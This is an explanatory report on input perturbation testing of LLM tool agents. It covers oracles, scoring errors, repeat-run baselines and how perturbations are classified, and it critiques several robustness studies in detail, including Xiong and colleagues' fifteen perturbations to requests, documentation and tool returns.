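# Input Perturbation Testing of LLM Tool Agents

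## Tool calls and how an input perturbation test works

Input perturbation testing measures how reliably a language model uses tools. A tester takes a task, makes one deliberate change to what the model reads, and checks whether the model still responds correctly. The models tested are tool agents, which answer requests by calling external functions, such as a weather service or a company database, and reading the results. Testers do this because, in real use, people phrase the same request in many ways, tool documentation has gaps, and services change the format of their output.

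Published failure rates range from a few percent to well over half. These figures combine the agent's real sensitivity to input changes with errors by the scoring program, tests in which the correct answer changed along with the input, and ordinary variation between runs. Understanding what happens in a single tool call helps separate these effects.

### One request, followed through the agent

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, discuss a request from a public benchmark of tool calls, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL): "What is the humidity level in Miami,Florida in the upcoming 7 days?" The model has no live weather data. It does have a list of tools, and for each tool an entry of tool documentation, which gives the tool's name, a description, and the name and type of each argument. The right tool here is `weather.humidity_forecast`.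 A short entry for it, in roughly the layout that OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes, could look like this (the descriptions and the `days` argument are illustrative):

```json
{
  "name": "weather.humidity_forecast",
  "description": "Get the humidity forecast for a location.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city"},
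      "days": {"type": "integer", "description": "Days to forecast"}
    },
    "required": ["location", "days"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the request and this entry together. In OpenAI's system, the hosting software inserts the tool definitions into the system message, a block of instructions read along with the conversation. The model therefore receives both the documentation and the user's request as text, and there is no obvious reason why the documentation's wording should matter less.

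The model then either replies in prose or writes a tool call, a structured output that names one tool and gives values for its arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "weather.humidity_forecast",
  "arguments": {"location": "Miami, Florida", "days": 7}
}
```

The model only writes the call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that, for tools a developer supplies, the developer's application extracts the arguments, runs the function and sends back the result. The model never receives the function's code. It has only the documentation and, after the call, the tool return, which is the resulting data or error message. If the documentation doesn't say that `location` must be a city and not a state, the model can learn this only from an error message or odd-looking data.

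The application adds the tool return to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The model writes either an answer or another call, and the loop continues until it stops producing calls. By then it has usually answered, but it may instead have refused or reached a length limit. One call should be enough for the Miami request. Other requests need a chain of calls in which the agent copies a value, such as a customer number, from one return into the next call. The full sequence of calls, returns and replies on one task is the trajectory.

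### What a tester can change

A tester can alter three inputs to the loop: the user's request, the tool documentation and the tool return. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang et al., 2025) organizes its experiments around the same three. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one of them. For the Miami task, a tester might reword the question, delete the description of `location` from the documentation, or rename the field that holds the humidity readings in the return. The tester changes one input at a time because the cause of a failure would be unclear if two had changed.

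A change to the return can affect only the next call or the final answer, not the call that produced it. The Miami task is therefore poorly suited to testing returns. A task with a chain of calls is much better, because a damaged return can cause wrong arguments in the next call.

Only some perturbations change the correct call, so the tester has to decide before the run what the agent should do in each case. For example, if the tester removes "Miami" from the request, the agent should ask which city the user means, and making the call with a guessed location is a failure.

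### The procedure

A basic test has five steps:

1. Run the agent on the clean, unperturbed input and record what it does.
2. Change one input and keep everything else fixed, including the model version and its settings.
3. Run the agent on the changed input.
4. Compare the result with the oracle, the standard for what a correct response to this input is.
5. Repeat over many tasks and count the passes.

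A tool call can run without an error and still be wrong. Xiong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets a region argument to "US" when the user asked about Australia. The tool accepts the value and returns data for the wrong country. A test therefore needs an oracle to determine whether the call was correct.

Oracles come in several forms. BFCL uses an answer key, which for the Miami request lists the function and accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" for `location`. Xiong and colleagues instead compare the perturbed runs with the agent's own correct trajectory on the clean input.

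The scorer is the program or model that compares the agent's output with the oracle. The oracle can omit a valid value, and the scorer can reject a match that any person would accept. BFCL's scorer checks `location` by exact match, so a call with "Miami, FL" fails.

The usual summary number is the failure rate, which Xiong and colleagues define as

$$FR = 1 - \frac{N_{pass}}{N_{total}}$$

where $N_{total}$ is the number of perturbed test cases and $N_{pass}$ is the number that pass. If 480 of 600 cases pass, the failure rate is 20%. On its own this is hard to interpret, since an agent that already fails 18% of the clean tasks has barely changed. Testers therefore also need the clean accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent passes on unperturbed inputs.

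### Why the clean input needs a second run

Clean accuracy from a single run is still not enough of a control, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Models normally pick each word with some randomness. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that even with the randomness turned off, outputs can differ because of software and hardware details.

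Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and rewording the tasks doesn't change that chance. A tester runs the original tasks once, keeps the 90 or so that passed, rewords them and runs them again. About nine will fail by chance alone, and the tester will report a 10% failure rate under rewording on tasks the agent had already passed.

The fix is to run the same clean inputs again and measure how often the result changes. This rate is the repeat-run baseline. In the example, it would also be about 10%, so rewording would show no effect beyond it. A perturbation has a demonstrated effect only if its failure rate exceeds this baseline by a sufficient margin, which depends on the number of tasks and repeats.

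### Where the clean tasks come from

Testers mostly borrow their tasks from existing benchmarks, and four of these recur in the literature on tool agents:

- **BFCL**, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe, covers single, parallel and multi-step function calls, along with cases where the model should abstain from calling.
- **ToolBench** is a collection of user requests that call for one or several real-world web services.
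- **τ-bench** places the agent in a conversation with a simulated user, whom it has to serve by calling tools.
- **GAIA** poses questions for general-purpose assistants, many of which take several steps of web browsing or file reading to answer.

### Metamorphic testing

Comparing a clean run with a changed one is a technique older than language models. Software engineers call it metamorphic testing, and *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 technical report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. They wanted a way to test programs when the correct output is unknown. For example, a tester may not know the square of 48,173 but knows that a correct program must return the same number for −48,173. If the two outputs differ, the program has a fault.

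In general form, a metamorphic relation is an implication between a relation on inputs and a relation on outputs:

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here $f$ is the system under test, $x_1$ is the source input and $x_2$ is the follow-up input the tester derives from it. For the Miami request, $R_i$ could be "$x_2$ rewords $x_1$ without changing its meaning" and $R_o$ could be "both runs produce equivalent calls". One relation covers any number of requests, so a tester can generate thousands of test cases without labeling them.

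The test measures only whether the two outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct. If they disagree, at least one is presumably wrong, but the test does not identify which. Both may be wrong even when they agree.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of those relations, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models did language tasks without tools: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, with rates ranging from 0% for some relations to 80% for one. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the source input was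 wrong, so this kind of testing misses many consistent errors.

Many of the violations were false alarms. The researchers inspected more than 900 by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. Applying that share to the 18% gives about 11%, but this is a rough estimate because they sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many it had produced.

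The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. In one case, an automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which arguably made the question unanswerable. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The text-similarity scorer sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. When the question was how Charles II was related to Charles I, it also counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, though Charles II was both.

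These models are old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current ones. The false alarms are more likely to recur, since they arise mainly from how testers build and score the tests. Scoring should be easier for tool agents because a tool call is a constrained output. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the output is also constrained to one of three fixed labels, comparing outputs produced no false alarms. Free-text arguments such as `location` are harder to compare. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares end states instead of text. It pairs two task descriptions if both should leave the system in the same state, for instance with the same meeting booked. This works for agents that change something, but not for requests such as a humidity forecast, which leave no changed state to compare.

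Cho and colleagues also re-ran every failing pair nine more times, 99,099 pairs in all. About 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. The researchers conclude that run-to-run variation is not a major concern. That seems too relaxed, because about 38% of the pairs counted as failures on the first run failed in five or fewer of the ten. They also re-ran only failing pairs, so the experiment gives no baseline for how much results vary across repeated runs on clean inputs.

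### Prompt sensitivity

The other line of work behind these tests concerned benchmark scores. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that how a prompt was written could substantially change a model's score. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) showed the same across 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the instruction changed the ranking of models as well as their scores. On one task, a model that came first under one wording came ninth under another.

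Later work attributed much of this kind of result to scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the same tasks in two ways. The conventional method either compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options or extracted an answer by fixed rules. The other method used a language model to judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, compared with half a point under the judge.

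Better fixed rules can also make scoring more stable. On a mathematics benchmark whose rules included a check for algebraic equivalence, rule-based scoring was about as stable as a language-model judge. Stability depended on whether the scorer could recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, which is also the difficulty with "Miami, FL".

Better scoring did not remove all the variation. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and that share was 48% on the hardest science questions. Average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so a steady average doesn't show that someone who asks about the humidity in Miami will get a correct answer however they word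 the question.

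## When a changed request should still produce the same tool call

Changes to a request fall into three classes, according to the response they call for. The Miami humidity request gives an example of each:

| Class | Changed request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Same call | "How humid will Miami, Florida be over the next seven days?" | The original call |
| Different call | "What is the humidity level in Miami, Florida in the upcoming 3 days?" | A call with `days` set to 3 |
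| Question or lookup | "What is the humidity level in the upcoming 7 days?" | Ask which city the user means, or look it up if a tool can supply it |

Let $C(x)$ be the set of acceptable responses to a request $x$, given the agent's tools and the conversation so far. A change from $x$ to $x'$ belongs to the same-call class if $C(x') = C(x)$. It belongs to the different-call class if $C(x')$ still consists of calls but shares none with $C(x)$. It belongs to the question-or-lookup class if the agent can no longer fill in the final call from what it has read and must first ask the user for the missing value or look it up.

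Harmless typos and most rewordings should produce the same tool call. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 22 kinds of perturbation, gives the example "Find teh type of gene mutaiton", followed by the ID of a genetic variant. The call shouldn't change because the request is still clear and the ID is intact.

The meaning of a failure rate is unclear until the tester assigns every case to a class. Suppose a test set has 100 changed requests: 60 rewordings, 20 with a new date or place, and 20 with a needed value removed. One agent responds correctly to all of them. Another ignores every change and repeats the correct call it made for the original request. If the tester scores all 100 against the original answer key, the first agent's failure rate is 40% and the second's is 0%. If the tester uses the right oracle for each class, the first agent's failure rate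 is 0% and the second's is 40%.

Even with the right oracles, a single pass rate depends on the mix of cases. An agent that answers every request with a question would pass 20% of this set, and it would pass more if the tester had removed more values. Pooling can also hide effects within a class. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), which tested social bias in question answering, not tool use, one model's bias score fell by 0.02 when the researchers rewrote questions in African American English and rose by 0.01 when they substituted synonyms. Both shifts are tiny, and they disappeared when the researchers pooled paraphrases of unknown type.

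Some published examples are hard to classify as same-call or different-call cases. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates incorrect information in a coding request by changing the target branch from "main" to "release". An agent that works on "release" has done what the user asked, so this looks like a different-call case, although the researchers' own rules exclude any edit that makes a different answer correct. (The example is schematic and may not match their actual test cases.) In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the perturbation adds a tool called `cou_info.cap`, which becomes the only choice scored as correct. The original `country_info.capital` is still on the list, and the model that chose it scored zero. The researchers attribute the model's choice to a bias toward clear names, but this could just as well be a same-call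 case with the wrong answer key.

### Hard cases

Anyone can recognize the word "subscription" despite a typo, but a typo in an account number usually produces another plausible account number. If the user types 48213 instead of 48231, the agent can't detect the error unless the number fails a check or a lookup returns someone else's name. The correct call therefore uses the number as typed, and the agent can't satisfy an oracle that still expects the original number. If a check fails, the agent should ask the user.

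It is less clear whether the tool call should stay the same when a name contains a typo. Zhou and colleagues told the model that inserted the typos not to change numbers, dates or proper nouns, but in one request for a hospital appointment it still changed the patient's name to "Jonh" and the doctor's to "Dr. Smmith". The agent could correct both names, copy them as typed, or ask the user. Asking about the patient's name seems sensible, since some people spell their names in unusual ways and the appointment will go on a medical record. The scorer for this task ignores capitalization but not spelling, so it accepts only the corrected names.

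A reviewer needs to know which tools are available to judge whether "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should produce the same call. If the only relevant tool is `cancel_subscription`, both requests should call it. If the company sells phone plans as well as a streaming subscription, the requests may refer to different products. If one tool cancels immediately and another turns off renewal, "end" could mean either.

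An indirect request such as "it's cold in here" loses more information. If the original was "turn up the heating" and the agent has a tool that raises the temperature by one step, it is reasonable to treat the two requests as equivalent, particularly because the action is easy to undo. If the original was "set the thermostat to 22 degrees", the indirect version omits the temperature, and no agent could recover it. If the agent also controls the windows, or if the user was only making conversation, the agent should ask a question or make no call at all.

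Deleting part of a request doesn't always remove information the agent needs. If a tester removes "(ja)" from "translate this into Japanese (ja)", the agent can still work out the language code, so the tool call should stay the same, even though the tester may have filed the case under missing information. Removing "(zh-TW)" from "translate this into Chinese (zh-TW)" does lose information, because the agent can no longer tell whether the user wants traditional or simplified characters.

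The missing value may also be somewhere else. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to work out how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer:

$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

Here the market values the buyer at 17.1 times earnings, the buyer acquires the target at 4.5 times earnings, and the target's earnings are 466. The perturbation deletes 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but the figure still appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open. The researchers say the agent must recover by asking the user for the number. Taken literally, this means an agent that found the number in the deck would fail, though most users would surely prefer that to being asked. The oracle should accept either asking the user or using the figure from the deck.

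Finally, a vaguer wording can create a choice without removing any value. In the Brazil task, the agent has one tool for a country's capital and another for its largest city. If the tester rewords "What is the capital of Brazil?" as "What is Brazil's main city?", the answer could be Brasília or São Paulo. The original call is still defensible, but so is calling the other tool or asking for clarification. None of the three classes fits, because $C(x')$ contains everything in $C(x)$ and more.

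A tester can either drop vague requests or list every acceptable response to them in the oracle. Dropping them gives cleaner numbers but leaves untested how the agent handles them, which matters because real users write many vague requests.

### How researchers check their changes

Language models write most of the changes in recent tests, so researchers need to confirm that each change did what they intended. Four studies of tool agents each check this differently. Three appear earlier in this report. The fourth study, *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds noise to users' messages and tool returns.

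| Study | Who or what checks | How much | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | One of the two researchers | 50 rewordings | Same meaning and same argument values |
| Zhou and colleagues | A model judge, GPT-5.4 | 196 pairs of texts | Equivalence on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Procedure not specified | All changes | The task stays solvable |
| Xu and colleagues | A separate verifier model | All changes | Four checks, described below |

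Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor needed rewordings that kept every argument value exact. For example, their model could turn a request about a $200,000 property with "an annual depreciation rate of 3%" into one about an asset that "loses 3 percent of its worth each year". A manual review of 50 of the 200 rewordings found no shift in meaning and no altered values. If those 50 were a random sample, up to about ten of the 200 (5%) could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level, which is small next to the reported drops in accuracy. A larger problem is that reviewing meaning doesn't test the answer key, so it can't catch cases like "Miami, FL", where the scorer rejects a valid value.

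Zhou and colleagues' judge compared original and changed texts for four kinds of change: typos, reworded requests, reworded tool descriptions and reworded argument descriptions. The mean scores were between 4.72 and 5.00, and no pair scored 2 or lower. The researchers take this as evidence that the changes preserve intent. But a 3 on their scale means that an argument or constraint has become ambiguous, which can change the correct tool call. Three of the 46 reworded argument descriptions scored 3. In one, the model had replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that followed the new description literally would pass 4 where the tool expects 2.

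The judge can also approve a change to a task whose original answer was questionable. In another of Zhou and colleagues' cases, the user wants to book a meeting with all the employees of Tencent who aren't traveling, and tells the agent to make only one tool call. The only real tool lists an organization's members. It can't book meetings or check travel, but the answer key still lists a call to it as the correct response. After the researchers reworded the tool's description, the model rejected the tool as unsuitable and made no call, which counted as a failure. The two descriptions may well be equivalent, but declining was arguably reasonable from the start, so a slight change in wording was enough to change the outcome.

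Wang and colleagues require solvability, which is a weaker condition than equivalence. It guarantees that some path to success remains, but not that the correct response is unchanged. In their example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The "inconsistent" version adds that the passenger thinks it is either one or three, depending on the ticket. This hardly contradicts the original request, and the agent should look up the reservation exactly as before. The "boundary probing" version also asks whether an extra suitcase would be acceptable and how to avoid the fee, so a complete answer needs more information and perhaps another lookup. Both tasks are solvable, but only the first should still produce the same tool call. In describing their method, the researchers write solvability as a yes-or-no condition and don't explain how they decide whether a task meets it.

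Xu and colleagues have the strictest procedure. A model that took no part in writing the change checks that:

1. only the intended input changed;
2. the goal and the expected answer are the same;
3. at least one path still leads to that answer, if necessary through a question to the user;
4. the task still runs.

A change that fails any check goes back for another attempt. For cases with missing information, the researchers also add a rule that the simulated user supplies the value when the agent asks for it. This procedure comes closest to assigning each case to a class before the run. It still relies on a model's judgment, and the second check is the hardest to apply, as the "main" and "release" example suggests. Repeated attempts also give the verifier several chances to accept a faulty change.

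None of these methods replaces the others, so a mix would probably work best. A verifier could check every case, people could check a random sample of the cases it accepts, and a separate review could check whether the answer key covers all the correct calls.

### Bias from the model that writes the changes

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for most of their rewriting but switched to the older GPT-4o mini to insert typos, because stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to insert them. A tester who overlooks this ends up with "misspelled" requests that contain no misspellings, and the agent looks more robust than it is. Comparing the original and rewritten requests character by character is an easy way to catch the problem. Inserting typos by a fixed rule avoids it but can make words unreadable, as in Cho and colleagues' "apitpul".

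A model may also do better on paraphrases it wrote itself. It tends to write phrasing to which it assigns high probability, and it may resolve ambiguity the same way when reading as when writing. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used the same two models to paraphrase multiple-choice questions and to answer them, so this bias may affect the results.

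There is little evidence from tool agents on whether a model does better on perturbations it helped create. Llama 3.1 70B wrote Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's rewordings and was also one of the nine models they tested. It lost 14 percentage points, the median loss, so it had no visible advantage, though scoring errors could have masked a small one. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose what to perturb and also tested it. It had the second-smallest relative loss of ten models on one benchmark but was in the middle on the other.

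None of these studies measures the bias directly, but it wouldn't be hard to do. Let two models each paraphrase the same requests and then answer both sets, and let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of model $i$ on the paraphrases that model $j$ wrote. The combined advantage on their own paraphrases is

$$(a_{11} - a_{12}) - (a_{21} - a_{22})$$

If model 1 just writes clearer paraphrases, both models do better on them and the effect cancels out. The remaining effect is the benefit a model gets from being tested on paraphrases it wrote itself.

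Human-written paraphrases avoid this bias, but models are still sensitive to their wording. Mizrahi and colleagues also tested instructions that people wrote after the models were trained, with 7 to 12 versions per task, and found inconsistencies similar to those with generated paraphrases.

### Typical and worst-case wordings

How a tester selects changes matters as much as who writes them. Some studies sample wordings to represent ordinary variation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which covers ordinary benchmark questions, picks at random from the original and five generated paraphrases of each question, then repeats the draw to measure how much accuracy varies. If $p(w)$ is the probability that the agent fails under wording $w$, this kind of test estimates the average of $p(w)$ over the wordings the generator tends to produce. This average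 matches the failure rate in real use only to the extent that users write like the generator.

Other tests search for wordings that cause failure, so they estimate something closer to the maximum of $p(w)$, which can be much higher than the average. Suppose each wording has an independent 5% chance of making an agent fail. A test that tries one random wording per task will measure a failure rate of about 5%. A test that tries ten wordings per task and keeps the worst result will measure $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

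Wang and colleagues' method is a search of this kind. They take a fixed model $G$ that rewrites an input $x$, and tune its instructions $\theta$ to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent, OpenAI's o3:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; L(\text{o3}, G(x;\theta)) \quad \text{while the task stays solvable}$$

Here $L$ is the loss in o3's performance. The same instructions are then used to generate noise for every agent tested. The categories of noise come from logs of real conversations, but the search picks instructions for how much they reduce o3's performance, so the failure rates don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

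A search also gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better search might find something more damaging. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, noise in the user's messages lowered o3's own success rate only from 70% to 68%, which suggests that the search found noise far less damaging than o3's worst case. The test measures how well noise designed for o3 transfers to the other agents.

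Xu and colleagues' changes fall somewhere between typical and worst-case. The researchers don't optimize the changes against any agent, but they instruct the generator to write ones that a careless agent will follow and a careful agent will notice. This makes the changed requests harder than a random sample of real requests, by an unknown amount.

The more useful estimate depends on who writes the requests. To estimate how often its customers will get the wrong humidity forecast, a company needs typical wordings, ideally from its own logs. If the agent can issue refunds, the worst case matters more, because some customers will keep rephrasing a rejected claim until one version works.

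## A study of fifteen perturbations to requests, documentation and returns

Xiong and colleagues changed all three of a tool agent's inputs in one experiment, so their results can be compared across the three. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2, an open model trained specifically to use tools. All four are far behind the agents of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The method is still worth studying in detail because its failure rates are easy to misread, for reasons that apply to any test built the same way.

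### From correct runs to perturbed ones

The researchers took requests from ToolBench and added others that GPT-4 wrote for given lists of tools. They dropped requests that were unsolvable from the start and tasks whose tools take no arguments. They then ran each model and kept 600 correct trajectories per model, each serving as the oracle for its own task. Applying 15 perturbations to each of the 600 tasks gives 9,000 perturbed runs per model.

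The four models may not have faced the same 600 tasks, because each was tested only on tasks it had already solved. The oracle is only one correct trajectory, though a task may have several. An agent that searches for "dark matter astrophysics" instead of "astrophysics dark matter" departs from the oracle without making a mistake.

The table below lists the perturbations, with illustrative examples based on the Miami humidity request:

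| Input | Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Remove the descriptions of required arguments | `location` loses the text "Name of the city" |
| Documentation | Remove all usage examples | The entry loses a sample call for Boston |
| Documentation | Substitute descriptions from unrelated tools | The description of `location` becomes "Currency to convert from" |
| Documentation | Change the data types | `days` becomes a string instead of an integer |
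| Documentation | Swap the descriptions of two arguments | `location` gets "Days to forecast" and `days` gets "Name of the city" |
| Documentation | Reorder the arguments | `days` comes before `location` |
| Request | Remove the first value | "What is the humidity level in the upcoming 7 days?" |
| Request | Remove the last value | "What is the humidity level in Miami, Florida?" |
| Request | Replace values with complicated descriptions | "Miami, Florida" becomes "the Florida city known for South Beach" |
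| Request | Add noise that resembles the values | The request ends with "My sister spent 10 days in Tampa." |
| Return | Replace field names with meaningless ones | `humidity` becomes `Object_1` |
| Return | Add a prefix to IDs | The station ID `4471` becomes `ID_4471` |
| Return | Convert field names to camel case | `relative_humidity` becomes `relativeHumidity` |
| Return | Convert field names to underscores | `relativeHumidity` becomes `relative_humidity` |
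| Return | Corrupt the JSON, the structured text format of the return | "..." replaces the closing brace |

How an agent should respond depends on the change. Reordering the arguments does not affect the correct call, omitting the city removes information the call needs, and changing a data type makes the documentation false. The study nevertheless uses the original trajectory as the oracle in all 15 cases.

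### Five failure types

To classify the failures, three annotators first read trajectories that ToolLLaMA had produced on a separate set of tasks. They sorted the argument errors into groups and revised the groups until their agreement was almost perfect (a Cohen's kappa above 0.9, on a scale that corrects for chance). The result was five types, each with a real case:

- Missing information: the call omits a value the task needs. A user asked for the likely gender of someone named Alex from the United States, and the agent sent the name without the country.
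- Redundant information: the agent fills in an argument that the user never mentioned. A project manager asked about jobs in the tech industry, and the agent restricted the search to the United States.
- Hallucinated name: the agent invents an argument. It tried to get page 5 of a message board by setting `page_size`, which the tool didn't recognize.
- Task deviation: a value conflicts with what the user wants. A user asked for the first three papers on dark matter, and the agent set the list of paper IDs to "0,1,2,3".
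- Specification mismatch: a value has the wrong type, range or format. A user asked about worldwide searches related to Bitcoin, and the agent entered "world" as the region, which the tool didn't support.

The types overlap. The dark-matter call could equally be classed as redundant information, since the user gave no IDs, or as a specification mismatch, since the tool rejected the format of the IDs in the call. In the Bitcoin case, the agent's last attempt set the region to "US", which deviates from the task because the user asked about the whole world.

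All five types concern arguments, so a run would pass if the agent filled in every argument correctly but then misreported the result. The researchers don't say whether people, fixed rules or a model sorted the perturbed runs into types. For task deviation and specification mismatch, they also computed Rouge-L, which measures how much of their word sequence two texts share. They report the share of these failures that scored above 0.8, meaning the text was nearly the same as the oracle's.

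### The main numbers

Each figure is the percentage of a model's 600 perturbed runs that had the failure:

| Perturbation | Failure type | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value removed from request | Task deviation | 58.2 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 41.7 |
| Last value removed from request | Task deviation | 58.8 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 44.3 |
| Wrong data types in documentation | Specification mismatch | 23.2 | 24.0 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
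| Wrong data types in documentation | Task deviation | 46.0 | 49.0 | 37.8 | 14.2 |
| Noise added to request | Task deviation | 20.7 | 19.5 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| Return fields in camel case | Task deviation | 19.0 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Return fields with underscores | Task deviation | 18.8 | 19.3 | 0.8 | 9.0 |

(Readers of the July 2025 preprint by Xiong and colleagues should ignore the group headings in its table of results, which don't line up with the columns. The first six columns are documentation, the next four are requests and the last five are returns.)

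Removing a value from the request has by far the largest effect on task deviation, at 42 to 59%. Wrong data types cause specification mismatches in 21 to 24% of runs, while no other perturbation causes them in more than about 7%.

When the documentation gave the wrong type for a parameter, the agent may have failed because it followed the documentation. If the documentation says that `days` is a string, an agent that writes "7" in quotation marks has followed it but doesn't match the oracle. The Rouge-L figures fit this explanation, since 29 to 58% of the flagged failures were nearly identical in text to the oracle, the highest share for any perturbation in all four models. Still, the share of successful tool calls fell from about 99% to 88% for the two OpenAI models and by similar amounts for the others. The wrong-type result shows how much harm false documentation does, which is different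 from an agent misreading good documentation.

### Does ordinary variation explain the 19%?

GPT-3.5-Turbo's arguments deviated from the task in 19% of runs after changes like writing `relativeHumidity` instead of `relative_humidity`, which remove no information. There are several reasons to think capitalization didn't cause this many deviations, and it would be surprising if it had, since the model had just solved all these tasks.

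A changed return can't have caused an error in the first call, but the researchers don't report at which call the deviations occurred.

Many of the conversions also change nothing. Converting a field name to underscores has no effect if it already uses them, and a one-word name such as `title` normally stays the same under both conversions. If no field name in a return changes, the "perturbed" run is a second run of the clean task.

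The rate also barely depends on what the researchers changed. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, ten of the 15 perturbations gave a task deviation rate between 18.3% and 21.5%. They include changes as different as deleting descriptions, adding noise to the request and corrupting the JSON. If the true rate were 20% for all ten, samples of 600 would scatter around it with a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{600}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

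The actual standard deviation of the ten rates is about 1.1 points, so they look like ten measurements of the same thing.

Xiong and colleagues use similar reasoning for hallucinated names. Because that rate is stable across perturbations, they attribute it to the model and not to its inputs. The same argument applies to the 19%. (It is actually weaker for hallucinated names, since none of the 15 perturbations alters the name of an argument in the documentation, which is the most obvious way to cause such an error.)

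The natural explanation is variation between runs, since the researchers kept only tasks that each model had already passed. They don't report a repeat-run baseline, how many times they ran each case, or the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words).

Another experiment suggests that the variation could easily be this large. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with identical inputs and simulated tools that always returned the same data. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers. GPT-4o-mini, the one model in both studies, was fairly consistent in which tools it called and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.90 between runs. Its arguments varied more. Yagubyan measured their consistency as the overlap between the arguments $A$ and $B$ at the same step of two runs:

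$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The argument overlap between two calls is 1 if their arguments are identical and 0 if they share none. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.66, so the calls must have differed in at least 34% of the comparisons. A strict scorer that used one run as the oracle for another would therefore report a failure rate well above 20% even without a perturbation. Across all six models, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, when a changed return has had little or no chance to affect the run.

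Much of this variation was harmless. For example, one run might look up "Alice" and another "alice" in a directory that ignores capitals. Yagubyan found no significant relation between how consistent the arguments were and how often the agent completed the task correctly. Some of the 19% may also be acceptable calls that were marked wrong because the oracle accepts only one trajectory.

It probably isn't all harmless, though. Xiong and colleagues also report task accuracy, which was only about 77% for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the renamed fields. They don't define this measure or give its value on the clean runs. But if it was near 100% there, as one would expect for tasks the model had solved, more than a fifth of the tasks actually failed the second time.

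### Rival explanations

Any explanation also has to account for ToolLLaMA-v2, whose rate was under 1%. One possibility is that the researchers ran it with little or no randomness but left OpenAI's hosted models at their default settings. They list a single graphics card as their hardware, which could run ToolLLaMA but not OpenAI's models.

Training could also matter. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced both ToolBench and the original ToolLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on ToolBench requests and their solutions. A model that has seen thousands of very similar tasks, or even the same ones, may produce the same call almost every time. Neither explanation requires ToolLLaMA to be better at reading renamed fields.

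A third candidate is instability in the tools, since ToolBench's web services can change or disappear between the clean run and the perturbed one. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried the services for *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of calls succeeded. They also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo three times on the same 200 tasks. Its pass rate ranged from 31.5% to 37.5% with one prompting method and from 46.5% to 55.0% with another, although part of that spread came from the model that graded the answers.

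Unstable tools are unlikely to be the main cause of the 19%. About 99% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's calls succeeded in most conditions that Xiong and colleagues tested, so they must have used working services or some kind of substitute. Unstable services should also have affected ToolLLaMA.

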